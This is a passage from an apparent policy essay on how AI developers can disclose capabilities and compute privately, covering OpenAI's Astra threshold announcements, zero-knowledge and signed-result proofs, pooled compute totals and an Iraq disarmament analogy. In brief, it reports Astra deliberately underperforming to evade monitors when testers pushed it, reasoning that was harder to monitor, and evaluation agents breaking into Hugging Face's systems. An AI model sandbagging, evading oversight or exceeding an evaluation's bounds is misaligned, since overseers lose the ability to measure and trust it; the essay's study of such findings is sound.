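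Unraveling could also affect AI developers if proofs about their models became easy to produce, although this is an inference from the economics and has not been observed in the industry. The developer with the best result on a safety test would prove it, the next best would follow, and a developer that stayed silent to protect an unreleased model would look as if it had failed. At present, that developer can say that it cannot prove its result without exposing its model, but a good zero-knowledge proof would remove that excuse. Silence would remain easier to defend if the result itself helped rivals, or if outsiders doubted that the developer had run the test. Developers also want to impress investors, which helps explain why some volunteer news of dangerous capabilities that a regulator would not welcome. Developers could agree to publish no proofs, but governments would be reluctant to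 enforce a rule that suppressed true evidence of safety.

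## Announcing that a model has crossed a capability threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI voluntarily announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company explains that it wanted to be open with the public and with safety and security experts about a possible change in what AI can do. Rivals could also learn from the announcement about a model they had no way to test.

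### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI judges its models against thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in 2023. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High threshold.

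"Astra is Critical" is a status claim, because the framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model if the safeguards are strong enough. In August, OpenAI announced more cautiously that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after several days of testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), from 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

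How much "cannot rule out" reveals depends on how readily a developer uses the phrase. Suppose a rival gave Astra a 20 percent chance of being Critical and expected OpenAI to issue the warning for any Critical model. If OpenAI would also issue it for a quarter of the others, the rival should raise its estimate to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50 percent.

If OpenAI would issue the August warning for only 5 percent of the others, the estimate rises to 83 percent. If the estimate is 50 percent, the August warning has conveyed 1.3 bits, more than half of the total, despite its cautious wording. The September designation conveys the remaining 1 bit.

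If a company issued the same warning about every model, readers would learn nothing about any particular one. OpenAI had earlier come close to this by planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. Doing the same for the Critical threshold would be expensive. For Astra, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release. These delays also made the announcement more believable, because a company that only wanted to impress investors would be less likely to delay its own product.

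### What rivals could infer about Astra

The announcement most directly showed rivals that the capability was attainable. A laboratory that had doubted this now had a reason to spend more on developing it, although OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model.

As evidence, the September post reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test while producing far less text, and it also found two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and, starting from an ordinary account, gained full control of a hardened operating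 system.

Outsiders needed some of this information to judge whether the designation was justified. They had less need to know that Astra required fewer tokens than its predecessor, and a competitor can learn something from that about how efficient OpenAI's models have become.

The August post also dated the finding to within about a week. Astra may have had the ability for longer, since OpenAI could discover it only by testing. A second August post, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), mentioned "rapid progress in our internal research". On 1 September the company added that it had restarted a large training run on 28 August, after holding back such runs for future versions of Astra. A rival that knows from experience how long such runs take could use that date to estimate when the next model would be ready.

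OpenAI did not say how far ahead it was, but a competitor could estimate the lead by comparing Astra with its own models. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February, about seven months before it designated Astra as Critical. A rival that reached a similar level in May and progressed at the same speed would expect to reach Critical in December, three months behind OpenAI. This estimate is rough, because companies define their thresholds differently and may test their models at different stages. An outsider who didn't know the rival's progress could not make the comparison.

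### Later thresholds and a continuous measure

OpenAI made further disclosures in November in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to help develop better AI.

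OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at this level that it was deploying externally. A careful rival might wonder whether an internal model had reached the level earlier. The claim may also be more useful to rivals than the one about cybersecurity, because it suggests that OpenAI's own research is getting faster.

Reporting that a model has reached one threshold but not the next reveals more than reporting only the first result, because it also puts an upper limit on the model's capability. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports both results for chemical and biological weapons, placing the model above the CB-1 threshold and below CB-2.

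On 22 November OpenAI went further and published a continuous measure, perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it has not seen. Lower perplexity is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he considers the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

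According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test data, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithm is natural, GPT-4 was as uncertain as someone choosing among

e^0.91 = 2.5

equally likely tokens, and the later model among 2.1. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He has therefore told rivals that the next important range begins less than half as far beyond 0.76 as OpenAI had already come since GPT-4.

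A rival can't easily place its own model on this scale. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that the test data come from OpenAI's internal code, and that other developers use different data. But the shape of the curve is still informative, and outside readers soon used it to draw conclusions about OpenAI's research and an unreleased model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz infers that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training, apart from one larger model. He also sees a large recent improvement in pre-training and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Others he mentions suspect that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, or some other measurement artifact, distorted the graph.

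| Disclosure | What users and governments could use | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August, "cannot rule out" | Attacks on well-defended systems might soon become easier | A strong unreleased model exists, and OpenAI recognized this in early August |
| 1 September, Critical | Why OpenAI was restricting access, and what it had tested | Astra needs fewer tokens, and a large training run has resumed |
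| 17 November, GPT-6.2 card | A released model may speed up AI development | OpenAI's research may be accelerating |
| 22 November, perplexity | A possible basis for shared limits | Where OpenAI's progress came from, and that a stronger model exists |

### Would rivals have found out anyway?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the first warning. Anyone could then use the model, and other organizations could benchmark it. If the release would have revealed the same information, the announcement revealed it less than a month early.

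This is a good reply about the model's general quality, but a weaker one about its cyber skills. OpenAI initially limited the advanced skills to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, so a rival using the public version would have had trouble measuring what the model could do without safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and has no product to sell, later published such measurements. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. These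 results match OpenAI's earlier ranking of the three models.

AISI's results also helped rivals measure OpenAI's progress. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports a median cost per successful run of $429 for the older model and $168 for the newer one, a fall of 61 percent between models released 75 days apart.

The reply fails for a model that is never sold. Customers cannot test it, so rivals have to rely on what its developer discloses. Rivals can infer even from an announcement of restraint that the developer has something it considers worth restraining.

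Governments' reactions are easier to see than competitors'. Engadget reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the AISI results "a significant step up in cyber-capability". The centre advised organizations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It was responding to the published tests of both models, so its reaction does not show that OpenAI's August warning alone would have had the same effect.

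A competitor that moved a launch forward or reassigned its chips because of Astra would have little reason to say why. The Vanguard USA found no mention in OpenAI's post or TechCrunch's report on it of another developer agreeing to the perplexity proposal, but a developer could learn from the figures without endorsing them. Pachocki's acknowledgment is better evidence that the figures are valuable to rivals, because he knows what OpenAI normally keeps secret.

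### Telling only a government

OpenAI could have given its August findings to a government and waited until the release to tell everyone else. Officials could have tested the model and warned operators of power stations or banks without naming the model. OpenAI had promised in the August post to involve government agencies in testing, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists AISI among the external evaluators, so a private channel was available.

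Much of the British advice would have worked without a public announcement. An organization can disconnect an old system without knowing which model threatens it. But an official at the National Cyber Security Centre said that none of the advice was new, only the urgency. If a government could not explain the urgency, companies might ignore the advice, as they had before.

Outsiders may also be at risk before a release. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a developer's internal tests can harm people who have never used its products. These people have some claim to know when a developer is testing a much more capable model.

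Confidential disclosure also makes it harder to hold the developer to its promises. OpenAI wrote its own framework and decides when a model has crossed a threshold. If OpenAI had told only officials about the August finding, nobody else could have asked whether the company was applying the controls it had promised. Officials might not ask if they wanted to use the model themselves or keep its abilities secret from other countries.

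OpenAI had options between full publication and silence. It could have given a government the test results at once while telling the public only that a model in development might be Critical and that it had tightened its security. The public statement could have left out the model's name and the night on which OpenAI reached its conclusion. Rivals would still have learned that the capability was probably attainable, but they would have known less about when OpenAI achieved it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) could then have given users the details they needed at release, including the finding that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

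### Why capability is harder to prove than compute

A compute claim comes down to arithmetic on records the developer has committed to, and part of a capability claim works the same way. A developer could commit to a model and a benchmark, then prove in zero knowledge that the model produced a certain score. It could even treat a successful attack on a known browser as a computation that a machine can repeat.

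Applying the Critical threshold requires judgment as well as a score. Somebody has to decide whether a browser counts as "hardened", which systems are "critical", how many successes amount to "many", and whether the test was fair. Mathur reports that a setup error in Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although the models still had no login details. Even a perfect proof that Astra completed the test would not have revealed the error.

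Proving that a model falls below a threshold is harder still. AISI describes its results as a minimum, because a model might do better with other tools or instructions. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 percent on that test. Twelve failures would imply, at the same confidence level, only that the rate is no higher than 22 percent, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. The model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing.

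### The drug-candidate proof

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that some claims that depend on outside judgment have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the verifier may work much longer than the original check took. They call the source of that judgment an oracle, meaning anything that a check can query without seeing how it works, such as a doctor or a laboratory experiment.

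Their result holds even for a weaker goal called witness hiding. The witness is the secret evidence behind a claim. Under witness hiding, the verifier may learn something about the witness but cannot recover a complete valid one.

In their example, a company has designed a drug and wants to convince a partner that the molecule passes all m laboratory tests. The molecule's structure is a trade secret. The laboratory will test any molecule, but whoever requests a test must submit the structure.

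In a hypothetical table with a row for each of 2^m possible molecules and a column for each of m tests, every result is an independent coin flip, so each molecule has a 1 in 2^m chance of passing every test. With 20 tests, there would be 1,048,576 molecules, and on average one would pass them all. In about 37 percent of such tables, none would.

Suppose none does, and a dishonest company picks a molecule at random. It runs the software an honest company would use, but whenever the software queries the laboratory about this molecule, the company changes the answer to "passed". The partner then receives exactly the messages an honest company would send if the molecule had passed.

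The partner can question the real laboratory, but the laboratory's answers about every other molecule are the same whether the company is honest or cheating. Unless the partner asks about the chosen molecule, it can't reliably accept an honest company and reject a cheat. In a reliable protocol, the partner therefore has to ask about that molecule, which it can do only if it knows the structure. When the company is honest, this means the partner has learned the trade secret.

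The proof puts a number on this conflict. Let α be the chance that the protocol rejects an honest company, β the chance that it accepts a false claim, and ε the chance that someone can recover a passing molecule from what the partner saw. For large m,

α + β + ε ≥ (1 − 2^−m)^(2^m) > 0.36.

If the protocol makes each kind of error only 1 percent of the time, ε is at least 34 percent. With enough tests, the partner would have had almost no chance of finding such a molecule by searching.

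Adding a second AI to argue against the company's claim does not help. If both debaters know the secret molecule, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the judge and the other debater together are in the same position as the partner in the example, and must learn the molecule to judge reliably.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle-based claim, but particular claims may still have private proofs. Similar molecules often behave in similar ways, so real laboratory results are not independent coin flips, and a verifier might be able to use that similarity. Questions to an oracle also need not contain the secret; for example, an expert can judge whether Astra's attack worked without seeing the model's weights. The neutron test for warheads lets an inspector watch an object being measured without learning its design, whereas the partner here has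 to hand over the structure to get an answer.

### Signed answers

The partner has to question the laboratory only because it can't trust the company's account of the results. Chiesa and colleagues therefore have the laboratory sign each result, together with the question it answers. Anyone with the laboratory's public key can then check the signature without asking the laboratory again.

The company keeps the signed results private. It proves in zero knowledge that it has a molecule and a set of results, that the results satisfy the agreed check, and that every signature is valid. A computer can check all of this without contacting the laboratory, so ordinary zero-knowledge methods work again. These methods require only a standard type of cryptographic hash function. To prove a false claim, a company would have to forge a signature or cheat in the protocol itself. A cheating company could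 pass one round of the basic protocol up to about three-quarters of the time, but its chance of passing 100 rounds is about 3 in 10^13.

The laboratory still sees the molecule, and it has to sign only genuine results and keep its key and the questions private. The method therefore lets a third party learn the secret instead of the partner. A signature proves only who gave an answer. AISI could have signed its Zero Energy results before noticing the setup error, and the signatures would still have been valid.

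An institute such as AISI could act as the laboratory for an AI model, testing it and signing the results along with a fingerprint of its weights. The developer could then prove to another government that the model met an agreed threshold without revealing its scores, the tests it passed or the date. The other government would still learn that the model was above the threshold.

A different rule could hide that too. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes OpenAI's 30 November proposal to require developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. As in the earlier example about compute and safety tests, a developer could use signed judgments to prove that one of two things was true, without revealing which. Here, an evaluator had either found its model below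 the threshold or approved its safeguards. The evaluator would know which, and rivals might guess if approving safeguards usually took months longer than finding a model below the threshold.

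## Pooled claims by several developers

A developer can also protect a fact about itself by joining a pooled claim, in which several developers make one verified statement, such as a total, without giving each one's share. An overseer might learn that three AI developers used 10^27 FLOP between them last year, but not how much each one used. How well this protects them depends largely on how unequal their shares are.

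### National totals under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on totals of this kind. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires each member state to declare how much of every Schedule 2 chemical the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous year. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in larger quantities, the state declares only production, imports and exports.

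Companies in the UK send their figures to a National Authority, which must give the national data to the OPCW by the end of March, according to UK government guidance. The American total also covers trading companies and other firms that report only imports and exports. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* says that the US government does not pass these firms' individual figures to the OPCW.

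If only one company in a country makes a chemical, the declared national total is that company's output. If there are two producers, an outsider can't separate their outputs, but each producer can subtract its own from the total to find the other's. Trade figures expose individual companies even more, because states have to break them down by partner country. If a country has five exporters of a chemical but only one sells to Chile, the figure for Chile reveals how much that company exports there.

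American companies have a legal interest in keeping such figures private. *Confidential Business Information*, a set of rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treats the type and quantity of chemicals a company produces as confidential. The convention protects a sole producer mainly by limiting who can read the total. The OPCW (2008) says it does not publish anything it receives from a member state without that state's consent. But other member states, whose governments may own a competitor, can request some of the confidential information that declarations contain.

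For most other organic chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention takes the opposite approach, identifying each plant site but giving only a range for its output. States must list sites that made more than 200 tonnes in a year, with the owner and address, and declare whether each site's output was under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. Since smaller sites are not listed, the lowest band covers 200 to 1,000 tonnes, a fivefold range.

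The bands are different for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. A site is listed if one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical, and the lowest band ends at 200 tonnes. A plant that makes more than 200 tonnes also makes its site eligible for inspection, so inspectors can tell from the band whether a site is eligible, while a competitor learns only roughly how large the plant is. An AI regulator could similarly ask for compute to within a factor of ten, which would reveal much less than the two significant figures in an EU notification.

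### Adding up secret numbers

The British and American totals depend on a government office that sees every company's figure. Developers from rival states may not trust any such office, but secure multiparty computation lets them calculate their total without it.

*PBM-VFL* (2025), a paper on training models with data from several organizations, describes a simple method in which each pair of developers agrees on a secret random number. One developer adds it to its figure and the other subtracts it, so these masks cancel in the total. Suppose developers A, B and C used 6, 3 and 1, in units of 10^26 FLOP. In the same units, A and B agree on 20, A and C on 45, and B and C on 8.

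| Developer | True figure | Masks | Figure sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +20, +45 | 71 |
| B | 3 | −20, +8 | −9 |
| C | 1 | −45, −8 | −52 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Whoever adds up the last column gets the right total but can't recover the true figures from it. Real systems use much larger numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so each masked figure looks completely random. If B drops out after agreeing on the masks, the sum is meaningless until A and C start again, and everyone can see who left.

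This method does not check the inputs, so C could enter 0.1 instead of 1. For the total to be verified, each developer would first have to commit to its training records, as in the systems for monitoring a single run. It would then have to prove in zero knowledge that the figure it sent was the committed amount plus the agreed masks.

Even then, the developers have protected only their inputs. *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) notes that participants can still infer whatever the result allows. Two developers who computed a total with perfect security would each learn the other's exact figure, like the two colleagues who averaged their salaries.

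### The p-percent rule

Statistics offices faced this problem long before AI developers did, because companies read the totals the offices publish about their industries. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the methods European offices use. Its chapter *Magnitude tabular data* warns that a company that feels exposed may refuse to answer the next survey or give false figures. Either would be a serious problem for any voluntary pool of AI developers.

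The chapter recommends the p-percent rule for judging whether a total is safe. Let X be the total, x1 the largest contribution and x2 the second largest. The total is unsafe if

X − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1.

The contributions left after removing the two largest must add up to at least p percent of the largest. Only this remainder keeps the second-largest contributor from working out the largest one's figure. In the example, B subtracts its own 3 from the total of 10 and knows that A used at most 7. A used 6, so B's estimate is only 17 percent too high. If p is 20, the remainder would have to be at least 1.2, but it is only 1, so the total fails the test.

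| Reader | Total minus the reader's own figure | Closest upper limit on a rival | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | B used at most 4 | 33 percent |
| B | 7 | A used at most 7 | 17 percent |
| C | 9 | A used at most 9 | 50 percent |
| Outsider | 10 | A used at most 10 | 67 percent |

B has the most accurate estimate, as the second-largest contributor does in general. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of a US government working paper, notes that if the largest contributor is safe from such an estimate, so are all the smaller ones.

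Simpler rules can still let one contributor closely estimate another's figure. Some offices require only that a total have at least three contributors, which A, B and C would satisfy. Others check that no single contributor accounts for more than, say, 90 percent of the total. The European handbook gives an example in which two companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The larger company accounts for only half the total, but the other can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the larger company's figure to within 2 percent.

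Adding a fourth developer, D, with 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP would raise the remainder to 1.5, and the total would pass. But anyone who knew the figures for both B and C could then put A's compute at no more than 6.5, only 8 percent above the true figure. Someone could know both figures without B and C conspiring. The handbook mentions a financial adviser who works for several companies, and a cloud provider that rents chips to both B and C would be in the same position. If some members publish their own figures, the other members' figures also become easier to work out.

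Rivals may also already have good estimates of each other's compute. Suppose only A, B and C are in the pool, and B knows C's compute to within 30 percent. C then used between 0.7 and 1.3, so A used between 5.7 and 6.3, and B can estimate A's compute to within 5 percent. The American working paper describes a stricter rule, under which the remainder must be at least p/q times the largest contribution if contributors can already estimate each other to within q percent. With p = 20 and q = 30, the remainder must be at least 4, which is more than B contributed. This rule suits frontier developers better because outsiders often estimate their compute, but a small group with one dominant member would rarely pass it.

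The developers could instead publish a wide band, as chemical plants do. If they say only that the total is between 5 and 20, B knows that A used at most 17, nearly three times the true figure. An overseer could still see whether the industry had moved into a higher band, but might miss several years of slower growth.

### Who runs the safety test

A secure computation can test the total before releasing it. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) proposes a system for AI data markets that releases a result only if it passes anonymity thresholds, including a minimum number of participants. Developers could build the p-percent rule into such a system, which would then withhold the total of 10 without showing anyone the three figures.

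Statistics offices usually keep the value of p secret. In an example from the American working paper, a reader uses other published figures to work out that a withheld total is between 80 and 120. If the reader also knows that the office protects totals by exactly 20 percent in each direction, they can work out that the total is 100.

This secrecy is hard to combine with verification. People let a statistics office choose p in private because they trust the office. Developers who want to avoid a trusted collector will probably insist on inspecting the program that decides whether to release their total, and then they will all know p. If the program withholds a total, they will also know that one developer dominates the group.

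Developers could also consent to disclosure. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* explains that British law allows a table to disclose information about a business if that business agrees in writing. Developer A might agree if everyone already knows it is the largest. But a developer that refuses when others have agreed may seem to have something to hide, which creates the same pressure to disclose that leads to unraveling.

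### When a member joins

Two totals that are each safe to publish can together reveal one developer's compute. Suppose A, B and C publish their total of 10, then a new developer joins and the total rises to 12. If nobody else's compute has changed, the newcomer used 2. The second total easily passes the p-percent test, since 3 remains after subtracting A and B, but the difference between the two totals has only one contributor.

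In practice the other developers' compute would change too. If B thinks the original three's compute could have grown by as much as 10 percent, it can only place the newcomer's compute between 1 and 2. The protection is weakest when reports come close together, because the original three have had less time to change.

The group could admit several new members together and apply the p-percent rule to them as a group. If only two join, each can subtract its own figure from the increase and estimate the other's, so at least three have to join. Three newcomers with figures of 6, 3 and 1 would still fail the rule, just as the original members did. In a small industry, the group might wait years for three suitable newcomers. Adding random noise would also obscure the increase, but with repeated reports it has the drawbacks described earlier for compute attestations.

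The same subtraction works across categories. The European handbook describes an economic sector with a total output of 56,600 and three subsectors, one of which is secret. The other two produced 47,600 and 8,002, so the secret figure is 998. Statisticians prevent this by also withholding the figure for a second subsector. If an international body published a world total for compute and a figure for every country except China, readers could calculate China's figure.

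### "None of us has crossed the line"

A group of developers might prefer to make a joint yes-or-no claim, such as "none of us has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP". If the claim is true, pooling gives no member any extra privacy, because the verifier learns that every member is below the threshold, just as it would from separate proofs.

If the claim is false, the group cannot prove it, and each innocent member can infer from the failure that another member has crossed the line. In a group of two, that must be the other developer, while in a larger group an innocent member has less reason to suspect each of the others. The table assumes that each member initially had an independent 20 percent chance of having crossed the line.

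| Members | Chance that a given member has crossed, to an outsider | Chance that a given other member has crossed, to an innocent member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 percent | 100 percent |
| 3 | 41 percent | 56 percent |
| 6 | 27 percent | 30 percent |

When the joint claim fails, a member that has crossed the line learns nothing about the others, because it knew the claim would fail whatever they had done. The members that stayed below the line gain information about the one that crossed, to its disadvantage.

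How much this matters depends on the rule. If the rule bans models above the threshold, a developer that has one has broken the rule and has little claim to secrecy. If the rule only requires developers to declare such models, the developer may have done nothing wrong, but its rivals now know that someone in the group has a larger model. The group could avoid this by using an either-or claim, like those described earlier, that every member either is below the threshold or has approved safeguards. A failure would then reveal only that someone had broken the rules.

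Innocent members also have a strong reason to clear themselves. In a group of six, each of them can separately prove that it is below the threshold, and once five have done so, everyone knows that the sixth is not. The joint claim therefore hides that developer's identity only while the others are willing to remain under suspicion.

### What AI developers and regulators pool

California's SB 53 will soon provide an official example of pooling. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the Legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The first one is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required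 reports.

Although pooling hides developers' identities from the public, the state still knows who they are. A developer's original report to the office gives the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the state can pass them to federal agencies.

The published report may still reveal something if there are few incidents. Suppose the total is five and the press has already covered four. Readers know that there was a fifth. If the report lists one incident as involving internal use, and none of the four in the press did, they can infer that the fifth happened inside a company. A developer that knows the incident was not its own has only a few competitors to suspect.

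*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, recommends avoiding narrative descriptions and using categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. If twelve incidents were sorted into three categories, each might contain four, but with twelve categories, many incidents would be the only one in theirs. Safety researchers would learn much more from the narrow categories, however, and most of all from the descriptions.

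Each annual report covers only the incidents reviewed since the last one, so readers can't find a single incident by subtracting one year's total from the next. This is an advantage over a running total, which would show every increase.

Developers also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says that they signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Its *Progress Update* says that these capabilities can include offensive cyber skills, the ability to act autonomously and help with developing biological weapons. It also says that members have shared information under the agreement.

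Pooling knowledge in this way is almost the opposite of making a pooled claim. A pooled claim informs an overseer without revealing each developer's position to its rivals, whereas a Forum member that reports a new capability tells its rivals and need not tell the public. Removing the member's name would do little to hide its identity if only one of the six companies was advanced enough to have the capability. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion, notes that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

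A Frontier Model Forum (2026) issue brief also describes voluntary briefings to governments about new capabilities or early test results. In each briefing, a single developer speaks for itself and agrees with the government on what is useful to share.

There seems to be no detailed public proposal for frontier developers to pool their compute figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a measurement that might suit such a pool: how AI companies divide their compute among activities such as training, serving customers and running models internally. A shift toward internal use could be a sign that AI systems are doing more of the companies' research. The paper describes the measurement as fairly feasible, because companies already track their compute closely to manage costs.

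A government could track the trend in internal use of compute through an industry-wide percentage, but the largest developer would dominate that figure. Suppose developers A, B and C each devote 10 percent of their compute to internal use, and A, the largest, then raises its share to 40 percent. The pooled share rises from 10 to 28 percent. B knows that its own share has not changed, and if it also knows that C is small, it can tell that A is responsible. An unweighted average of the three percentages would rise only to 20 percent, and B could not tell from it whether A or C had changed.

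### Accountability without names

A pooled claim protects careless developers as well as careful ones. Suppose three companies announce that their models refuse 98 percent of dangerous requests on average. Two of the models might refuse 99.9 percent and the third only 94.2 percent, so the third would fail 58 times as often as either of the others. Customers would not know which model to avoid, and its developer would bear only part of the damage to the group's reputation.

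The companies could instead announce that every model refuses at least 95 percent. This would be more useful to customers, but the group could not prove it without first improving the third model or leaving it out. If it left the model out, customers would see from the missing name that the model falls below 95 percent, which they could not see from the average.

Aviation offers a partial solution, because it pools routine reports but investigates serious accidents individually, and investigators can name the airline in a published report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes the EU rules, which make reporting mandatory, require identifying details to be removed, and treat the person reporting non-punitively. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, adds that aviation separates the airlines from the regulator, and both from the accident investigators. It warns that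 without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

An AI pool could make a similar distinction. Each developer would commit to its own figure before the group calculated the total, and the group would agree in advance on when an investigator could open the individual records, such as after a serious incident or if the total exceeded an agreed limit. Developers would have to accept that the investigator could learn their secrets even if they had done nothing wrong, since one member's large run could push the total over the limit and allow the investigator to open everyone's records.

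Under the convention, chemical weapons inspectors receive plant addresses as well as national totals. The addresses allow them to visit plants, and the totals help them notice when declarations are inconsistent. A compute total without a list of sites could show that a country's developers had used more than they were allowed, but inspectors would not know where to go.

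## Iraq's concealed disarmament

In the 1990s, UN weapons inspectors had many sites to visit in Iraq, but Saddam Hussein's government repeatedly denied them entry to some. American officials concluded that he was hiding banned weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the CIA-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*. Saddam may have been hiding the fact that he had disarmed.

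### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons program and its longer-range missiles. The Arms Control Association explains that the Council's resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the end of sanctions to disarmament. By 1995 the sanctions had brought Iraq close to bankruptcy, so it had a strong reason to provide that proof.

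The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) describes how Iraq made it much harder to prove that it had disarmed. Iraq at first declared only part of its missile and chemical programs and hid its biological and nuclear ones. The inspections were more thorough than Saddam had expected, so in July 1991 he ordered his son-in-law, Husayn Kamil, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq failed to document the destruction, so it lacked the records to show that the weapons were gone. One presidential adviser later thought the decision to destroy them secretly had harmed Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait.

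Iraq also gave inspectors good reason to distrust its later denials. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. After Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan the next month, Iraq had to withdraw that account and admit to a larger program.

According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam wanted to end the sanctions, keep his regime secure and preserve the knowledge needed to rebuild the weapons later. He told his scientists to keep their plans in their heads. Meanwhile, a former employee of the military industry recalled signing a pledge to obey the UN restrictions on pain of death. As far as anyone has been able to establish, the statement "Iraq has no banned weapons" was true, but it didn't mean that Saddam had given them up for good. The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the war, notes that the Survey Group still allowed for a small possibility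 that some weapons remained.

Iraq said publicly that it had complied, but few of its enemies believed this, so they remained almost as uncertain as before. Confirmation from the inspectors would have ended most of that uncertainty.

### Keeping Iran in doubt

One explanation for the obstruction is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group, testified in 2004 that Saddam said he "purposely gave an ambiguous impression about possession as a deterrent to Iran", according to the Acronym Institute.

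Saddam had reasons to want others to think Iraq still had banned weapons. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's ground offensives in the 1980s and that missile attacks on Tehran had broken its political will. He also thought his weapons had deterred the American-led coalition from continuing its attack after it freed Kuwait in 1991. Senior Iraqi officials all considered Iran their country's main enemy in the region. If Iran believed Iraq still had the weapons, Saddam could get some of their benefit without having them.

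*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites an account by Woods, Lacey and Williamson in which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons. He flatly rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack.

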